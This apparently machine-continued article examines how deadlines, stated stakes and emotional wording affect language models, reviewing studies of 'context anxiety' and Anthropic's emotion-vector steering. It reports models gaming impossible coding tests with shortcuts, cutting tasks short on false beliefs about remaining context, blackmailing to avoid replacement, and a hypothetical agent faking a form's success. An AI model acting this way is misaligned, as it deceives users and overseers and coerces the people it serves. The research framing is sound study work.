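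The figure is also an average over assumed deadlines from 10 seconds to 30 minutes, with 85% of the weight on deadlines of five minutes or more, so it mostly measures the value of reasoning when there is plenty of time. An earlier test on 120 borderline fault cases better shows the effect of a short deadline. In that test, Haiku reasoned at medium effort and took 21 seconds on average. Reasoning was worth 3.03 points with a 60-second deadline and 0.30 points with a 10-second deadline, though the interval for the 10-second result includes zero.

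### Telling the model about a real limit

If stated deadlines make models hurry, a model told it has 2.1 seconds should answer sooner than one told it has 60. For 600 of the samples, Haiku answered once under each limit. At low effort, 54.5% of its answers arrived within 2.1 seconds when the prompt gave the 2.1-second limit, compared with 51.8% when the prompt gave 60 seconds. That is a difference of 16 answers, which could easily be due to chance.

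This may be partly because of how the prompt gave the time limit. In a printed example, a cutoff at 17.1 seconds appears within a long data record. The model has to subtract 5 seconds for the time of the measurement and 10 for removing the sample to find that it has 2.1 seconds. That is a much weaker signal of urgency than three exclamation marks. A later comparison, with Haiku and the larger Claude Opus 5.5, again found little difference between prompts with the true deadline and prompts that allowed 60 seconds. The value delivered changed by at most 0.02, although effects of up to nearly 0.05 remain possible.

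A model also lacks information about some of what uses up its time. When the researchers ran Qwen3-8B on a single graphics processor and raised the number of simultaneous requests from 8 to 56, the share of reasoned answers that met a 45-second deadline fell from 79.2% to 1.4%. The answers were only slightly longer, but the machine was busier, and nothing in the prompt indicated this.

A developer with a real deadline can handle it outside the prompt, either by choosing the effort setting from measured answer times or by sending the request at both low and higher effort and using the slower answer only if it arrives in time. On recorded answers, sending both requests did slightly better than always using the better single setting, and it cost 1.8 times as much as low effort alone. A live test of this method was inconclusive.

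### A context window that seems nearly full

In long coding sessions, the limit that matters most is often the context window, the maximum number of tokens a model can take into account at once, including its own output. An agent that fills the window halfway through a repair has to summarise or drop earlier material before it can continue.

Cognition's *Rebuilding Devin for Claude Sonnet 4.5* (2025) describes how Anthropic's new model behaved in Devin, the company's coding agent. As the model approached the end of its context window, it summarised its progress and settled on fixes more quickly. Some of this is sensible, but the model also took shortcuts and left tasks unfinished when it believed the window was nearly full, even with plenty of room left. Cognition calls this "context anxiety", though its account is about the model's behaviour and apparent mistake about the remaining space,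 not about feelings.

The model consistently underestimated how many tokens it had left. Its wrong estimates were also very precise, which can mislead a user because an exact figure looks like a reading from a counter. The effect is like that of a claimed deadline, except that the model makes the false claim itself.

The model also wrote more notes and summaries as its context window filled, and at times it spent more tokens on summaries than on solving the problem. A measure of effort based on output would count these notes and summaries as effort, even though the notes sometimes left out important details of the task and Devin did worse when Cognition relied on them instead of its own memory system.

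The company tried two remedies. It told the model not to wrap up early, which required reminders at both the start and the end of the prompt. It also switched on a version of the model with a million-token window but capped its use at 200,000 tokens. The model then seemed to have ample room, and the shortcuts reportedly went away.

The second remedy changes the apparent limit but not the amount of text the model has to handle. Models may work less well on very long inputs for other reasons, such as losing track of early details. If that were the whole explanation, offering a larger window that the agent may not use shouldn't help. So the account supports the idea that the model was reacting to how much room it thought it had.

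Cognition's report describes what engineers saw, but it includes no controlled comparison or count of the tasks the model cut short before and after the change. The 12% improvement that Cognition reports on its own tests is for the whole rebuilt agent, so it doesn't measure the effect of this change alone. A proper experiment would give the model the same long repairs with an apparent window of 200,000 tokens and with one of a million, and stop both at 200,000. Comparing the number of unfinished repairs and skipped tests would show how much work the model leaves undone because it underestimates its remaining room.

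## Why framing might change behaviour

Cognition's engineers saw Claude Sonnet 4.5 cut its work short when it seemed to be running out of context, but they couldn't see what happened inside the model. Most experiments on framing have the same limitation because they only compare prompts with results. Zhao and colleagues describe the causal mechanisms as underexplored.

Four explanations fit at least some of the results. Several could be true together, and each leads to a prediction that an experiment could disprove.

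### Imitation

In pretraining, a model learns to continue text written mostly by people. In that text, serious wording often comes before careful work, as in an accident report or the instructions for a surgical device. A model that follows this pattern would respond to a serious request with work that looks careful, even if it had never been trained to please anyone.

If stakes statements work because a model imitates the kind of text that usually follows them, their style should matter as well as their meaning. "An error here would have serious consequences for the company" reads like part of a careful document. "omg pls dont mess this up, my boss will kill me" describes similar stakes, but on the internet a hasty reply is more likely to follow it. If both sentences make a model equally careful, imitation isn't the main cause. The imitation explanation also implies that a model with only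 pretraining should take more care when the prompt describes high stakes.

Some of the evidence on writing fits the idea that models imitate a prompt's tone. In Zhou and Ackerman's experiment, the effort instruction raised the number of rare words by about 10 per 1,000 in essays and grant abstracts and by about 6 in incident reports. The model may have been matching a solemn tone, but it may also have used rare words because they impress judges. On exam questions, the rawest outbursts that Zhao and colleagues tested rarely changed accuracy much, so any imitation there probably affected the style of the answer more than its content.

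### Inferred instructions

Later training rewards answers that people rate highly. People rarely spell out everything they want, so a model does better if it infers the rest. It may treat "this matters" as short for "be thorough".

If a stakes statement works by filling in missing instructions, it should lose its effect once the prompt spells out what the user wants. When a developer with a billing bug lists every test she needs, adding "My job depends on this" should change nothing. If she writes "My job depends on this, so answer in one sentence", the model should answer in one sentence. If mentioning her job still leads the model to run checks beyond her list, it is doing more than filling in missing instructions.

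This explanation best fits the results on open-ended work, where asking for effort improved the writing but promising a preferred outcome didn't. It also fits the typing game, which scored higher when the prompt asked for quality. A better test would add a stakes statement to a request that was already complete, which neither experiment did.

### Distraction

A language model builds each new token from many weighted mixtures of the text so far. The weights in each mixture add up to 1, so if a sentence about the developer's job takes 2% of the weight in one of them, 98% is left for the bug report and everything else. The sentence should take little weight from the bug report overall, because there are many mixtures and the model learns in training to give irrelevant text little weight.

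If a framing lowers accuracy only by distracting the model, "My desk faces the window" should lower it as much as "My job depends on this", and several irrelevant sentences should lower it more than one. The distractor control that Joshi and colleagues added late in their study gives this explanation some support. Distraction can't explain why a framing would improve an essay or make it longer, so at most it explains the small losses on exam questions.

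### Internal states

A framing might also activate a pattern inside the model that changes how the model works. Researchers can test this by changing the pattern directly while keeping the prompt the same. If this explanation is right, a framing should change the pattern before it changes the behaviour, and cancelling the change in the pattern should remove the framing's effect on behaviour.

The main evidence comes from Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), a study of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The researchers found the patterns in four steps:

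1. They listed 171 words for emotions, from "happy" and "afraid" to "brooding" and "proud".
2. They had Claude write short stories in which a character experiences each emotion. There were 205,200 stories, according to *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model* (2026), which makes 1,200 per emotion.
3. They fed the stories back through the model and recorded its activations, the numbers it computes while it processes text.
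4. For each emotion, they identified the pattern of activations characteristic of its stories.

Such a pattern is a vector, a list of numbers that works like a direction. Suppose a model's activity at some point were just two numbers, (2, 1), and the direction for "desperate" were (0.6, 0.8). Multiplying the matching numbers and adding the results gives the strength of the pattern, 2 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2. Researchers steer the model by adding a multiple of the direction to its activity during a run. Adding three times the direction gives (3.8, 3.4) and raises the strength from 2 to 5. Real models use thousands of numbers, but the arithmetic is the same.

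Since Claude wrote the stories, the vectors might have captured only its clichés about each emotion. The researchers therefore tested them on a large collection of other documents, where each vector responded most strongly to passages clearly linked to its emotion. They also measured the vectors just before Claude replied to a user who reported taking Tylenol and asked for advice, changing only the dose between prompts. As the dose rose from 500 to 16,000 milligrams (figures from The Decoder's *Anthropic discovers "functional emotions" in Claude that influence its behavior*), "afraid" rose and "calm" fell. This shows that the vectors respond to more than emotional words.

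The vectors also predicted which of 64 activities the model would choose, and steering with a pleasant emotion while the model read an option made it choose that option more often. One of the appealing activities was to "be trusted with something important to someone". But Zhou and Ackerman found that a model can prefer an outcome without working any better for it, so this preference doesn't show that expressing trust improves the model's work.

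### Tests that no honest program can pass

To see whether the patterns affect the quality of work, Anthropic gave Claude coding tasks with requirements it couldn't meet. In one, Claude had to write a function that could sum a list of numbers within an impossibly short time limit. Its first program was correct but too slow. It then found that all the test lists shared a mathematical property that allowed a shortcut, and submitted a program that relied on it.

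Suppose every list used to test a summing program is evenly spaced, like 3, 5, 7, 9. The program can pass by multiplying the count by the average of the first and last numbers, 4 × (3 + 9) / 2 = 24, without reading the numbers in between. But it can give users wrong sums for other lists. For 3, 5, 7, 100, it returns 206, while the true sum is 115.

The "desperate" vector was low during Claude's first attempt and rose after each failure. It spiked when the model considered cheating and subsided once the shortcut passed the tests. Repeated failure could have caused both the rise and the cheating, so the researchers tested whether the vector itself had an effect by steering the model on a set of similar tasks. Steering with "desperate" increased test gaming, and steering with "calm" reduced it. The direction of the change therefore matters, because steering with "calm" should also have increased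 cheating if interfering with the model's activity simply damaged its judgement.

The model's written reasoning did not reliably show what the steering had done. When the researchers turned "calm" down, the model cheated more, and its reasoning included outbursts such as "WAIT. WAIT WAIT WAIT." When they turned "desperate" up, cheating rose by as much, but some of the reasoning read as composed and methodical. Someone checking a coding agent's log for signs of panic could therefore miss the change.

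In a different test, an early version of the model played an email assistant that was about to be replaced and had found material it could use for blackmail. It did so in 22% of runs. Steering with "desperate" raised that rate and steering with "calm" lowered it. Turning down "nervous" also raised it, which suggests that not every unpleasant emotion makes a model behave worse. The "nervous" pattern may be part of what makes it hesitate.

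Anthropic also shows the "desperate" vector activating late in a coding session, as Claude remarks on how fast it is using up its token budget. Cognition saw "context anxiety" in the same model, and this activation could be part of the reason. But it is a single example, and Anthropic didn't report whether the model cut corners afterwards.

### Results from other models

Similar patterns appear in a later model, Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic's system card reports that the "desperate" and "frustrated" patterns rose when the model repeatedly failed at a task, in some cases just before it gamed a test. The researchers also averaged 40 cases in which the model kept writing a different word from the one it intended. Patterns such as "stubborn" and "outraged" spiked at the first wrong answer and returned to normal when the model recovered. In these cases, the patterns rose in response to trouble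 with the task, without any anxious remark from a user.

Hong (2026) repeated part of the Claude study on Llama 3.1-8B, a much smaller open model, and 9 of 11 planned checks passed. The vectors formed and tracked emotional content as they did in Claude, but steering changed the model's behaviour differently. *Replicating the Geometry* applied the method to Gemma 2-27B before any assistant training and did not test steering. Independent evidence is therefore stronger that the patterns exist than that they affect behaviour as they do in Claude.

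Sun, Li and colleagues (2026), in *How Emotion Shapes the Behavior of LLMs and Agents*, steered Qwen3-8B along three scales: how pleasant an emotion is, how intense it is, and how much control it implies. Accuracy tended to peak at moderate settings and fall towards the extremes. Moderately raising intensity improved accuracy by 4.7% over the neutral setting. That gain compares the best of several settings with neutral, so it has the same bias as the best-phrase gains in the EmotionPrompt paper.

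Their control experiment is more convincing. On logic questions, steering the features tied to pleasantness made accuracy vary by 34.1% of its average, compared with 3.4% for randomly chosen features. The chosen features therefore affect accuracy more than random ones, but the experiment doesn't show that this is because they represent emotion. Steering a meaningful pattern with no emotional content might have as large an effect. *Steering towards "automated grading" degrades alignment* describes such a pattern in Qwen3.6-27B, which represents the belief that a program will grade the answer. Steering with it also changed how much the model gamed tests.

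### From steering to a user's sentence

Steering shows that an internal pattern can cause a model to take shortcuts when researchers induce it directly, but not that a user's sentence such as "I'm terrified of losing my job" would have the same effect. The sentence would have to activate the pattern, and the pattern would have to be strong enough to matter and last until the model does the work.

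Models respond to emotional wording. *Whether, Not Which* (2026) finds that their early layers detect whether a text is emotional and later layers identify the emotion. The Tylenol prompts show that a fact stated by the user can change a pattern in the model's internal activity just before it replies. However, a dangerous dose changes the task because it calls for different advice, whereas a remark about the developer's job does not change the bug that needs fixing.

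The effect may also fade. Anthropic found that the vectors are mostly "local", meaning they reflect the emotion relevant to the text the model is processing or about to write. A fearful sentence could activate the "afraid" vector while the model reads it but have no effect by the time the model edits line 40. The model might also respond with an emotion different from the user's. When a user wrote "Everything is just terrible right now", the "loving" vector rose before and during the reply.

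An experiment could test the whole chain. It would use solvable and impossible coding tasks, each with a plain prompt, an anxious sentence and a neutral sentence of the same length. The researchers would record the "desperate" pattern throughout every run. They would then repeat the runs with the anxious sentence while subtracting just enough of the pattern to bring it back to its level under the plain prompt. Suppose the model cheats in 30% of runs with the plain prompt, 40% with the anxious one, and 32% with the anxious one after the subtraction. The pattern would then account for

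(40 − 32) / (40 − 30) = 80%

of the effect. Subtracting a random direction of the same size should leave the rate near 40%.

*Relational Intervention During Functional Collapse in Large Language Models* (2026) suggests two refinements. It introduces emotional text after a model gets stuck on a broken tool, which is when a state like desperation should matter most. It also includes a scrambled version of the text. If the scrambled version has the same effect, the effect comes from the vocabulary rather than the meaning.

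### Attempts to test the link

Usman's study of small models comes closest to addressing why framing might change behaviour, because it measured both behaviour and internal activity after framed messages. Qwen 3.5-0.8B worked on four coding tasks made impossible by their rules, such as reversing a text of any length in a fixed time without a loop. After its first attempt, it received one of eight follow-up messages, with 20 runs per message.

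The "pressure" message produced signs of a shortcut in 11 runs and the "calm" message in none. But the pressure message says that "a narrow shortcut is acceptable", which gives the model permission to cheat. Usman detected shortcuts by searching the replies for certain phrases, and two of them, "narrow shortcut" and "visible tests", appear in the pressure message. The list of honest phrases includes "cannot" and "general case", which appear in the calm message. A model that merely repeated its prompt would therefore have produced much the same result.

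A more reliable measure is whether the code passed the visible tests but failed some hidden ones. This happened in three runs after the pressure message and in none after the calm one, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p is about 0.23).

The internal measurements don't explain why framing might change behaviour either. Usman recorded the model's activity at the last token of each reply, after the work was over. A difference at that point may reflect what the model had just written, so it can't show what led the model to write it. The size of the difference also didn't predict cheating. It was largest after a message that the system was down and every minute counted (41.0, with shortcut phrases in 3 runs) and smallest after the pressure message (24.1, with shortcut phrases in 11 runs).

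Usman tried steering on only four multiple-choice prompts. Adding the pressure direction raised the probability of choosing a shortcut from 51.8% to 58.7% in a 2-billion-parameter model but lowered it from 15.8% to 11.8% in a smaller model.

*AI emotions and aligned behavior*, a blog post about a project from a 2026 AI safety course, tested prompts without measuring anything inside the model. DeepSeek V4 Pro attempted 20 easy programming problems with contradictory tests, five times each, with instructions to pass "by any means necessary". It cheated in 83% of attempts. The rate rose to 99% when the prompt included a promise of pleasant text for not cheating, and to 97% when it included a threat of distressing text for cheating. The blogger suspects that any mention of cheating suggested it to the model.

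A note that some tests might be impossible lowered the rate to 67%. The blogger attributes the drop to relief from desperation. But the note also included instructions not to cheat and to write the most correct solution possible, which the model may simply have followed. The post leaves open whether the emotion vectors changed.

### One small web page, four predictions

Suppose a florist asks a coding agent for a web page with her opening hours, a map and a contact form. She sends the request once as it is and once with the added sentence "My shop's survival depends on this page." The explanations predict different effects from that sentence.

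| Explanation | Length | Checks | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation | Longer and more formal | More talk of checking, perhaps no more actual checks | Little change |
| Inferred instruction | Longer, with extras such as a layout for phones | More tests, if the agent can run them | Better where the extra tests catch a mistake |
| Distraction | No change | No change | Slightly worse, such as a wrong closing time |
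| Internal state | Depends on the state | Fewer under "desperate", perhaps more under "nervous" | Worse if the agent takes shortcuts |

If the longer page also had a better form, the natural guess would be that the model inferred instructions, but imitation could also produce that result. The florist could separate the two by listing everything she wants, including the phone layout and a test of the form, and sending the list with and without the sentence about her shop. If the sentence no longer makes a difference, the model had been inferring the listed instructions from it. Writing the sentence once in formal prose and once in careless slang would test imitation, and a remark about the weather would test distraction.

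An internal state like desperation probably wouldn't affect the florist's page much, because the task is easy and, in Anthropic's experiments, the "desperate" pattern grew stronger as failures accumulated. It might matter if the form kept failing to send. An agent that had run out of ideas could make the form display "Message sent" whether or not the message was sent, and the florist would find out when no orders came in. A stakes statement would add to that risk only if it strengthened the pattern, and nobody has yet shown that it does.

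### Whether to call it desperation

The explanations also overlap. Anthropic found that Claude's emotion vectors come from pretraining and that later training changes how they activate. The company compares the model to a method actor who has to get inside a character's head. On that view, the vectors are part of how a model imitates people under pressure, so the explanations based on imitation and on internal states could describe the same process at two levels.

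Anthropic uses this to defend describing models in psychological terms. Calling the model "desperate" refers to a pattern that researchers can measure and change, and the word helps them guess where else to look for it. The same vector rose when tests kept failing, when tokens ran low and when the email assistant faced replacement, and a person might feel desperate in each of those situations. An engineer who avoided such terms might never have compared the three situations. The company concedes that attributing human emotions to models can lead to misplaced trust. After the study came out, critics on social media accused the company of doing this, The Decoder reports.

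Peiris (2026) objects in *Functional Emotions or Situational Contexts?* that a vector extracted from stories about desperate characters could represent their situation rather than their emotion, since such characters are usually running out of options. Steering with the vector would change behaviour in either case. On this reading, when a shortcut passes the tests, activation of the "desperate" vector falls because the model now has a way forward, not because it feels relieved.

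Peiris describes an episode in the Mythos Preview system card in which the model tried to prove an unprovable inequality. "Desperate" rose during the attempts and fell once the model settled on a trivial approach. "Hopeful" and "satisfied" then rose as it presented a wrong proof. Peiris finds the positive emotion odd because the model had achieved nothing, but this argument seems weak, since people are often pleased with wrong proofs. Steering with "desperate" left the model sounding composed, but that is also weak evidence, because a state can affect choices without affecting tone.

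The system card links unpleasant emotions to both misbehaviour and restraint. The "desperate" signal rose before some test gaming, but steering with negative emotions made the model stop and think before destructive actions, as did steering with a personality trait such as perfectionism. Situations, such as being stuck or having to be careful, explain both results more easily than a rule about good and bad moods.

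Peiris proposes running both kinds of measurement on the same episodes. If patterns for gaming a test become active before the "desperate" vector or at the same time, desperation is probably a by-product of the situation. If the model hides a rule violation while its emotion vectors don't change, monitoring those vectors would miss some of the behaviour that matters most.

The two readings also imply different effects for users' messages. If the vector represents an emotion, a frightened message might activate it even when the task is easy. If it represents a lack of options, the message should have little effect on it unless the message also removes an option, for instance by forbidding the agent to ask for more time. Until someone tests this, "the 'desperate' pattern rose" is a safer description than "the model became desperate", because it reports what was measured and doesn't suggest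 that reassurance would help.

None of this settles whether models feel anything, and Anthropic doesn't claim that they do. Peiris's proposed tests wouldn't settle it either, because they would only show which patterns drive behaviour.
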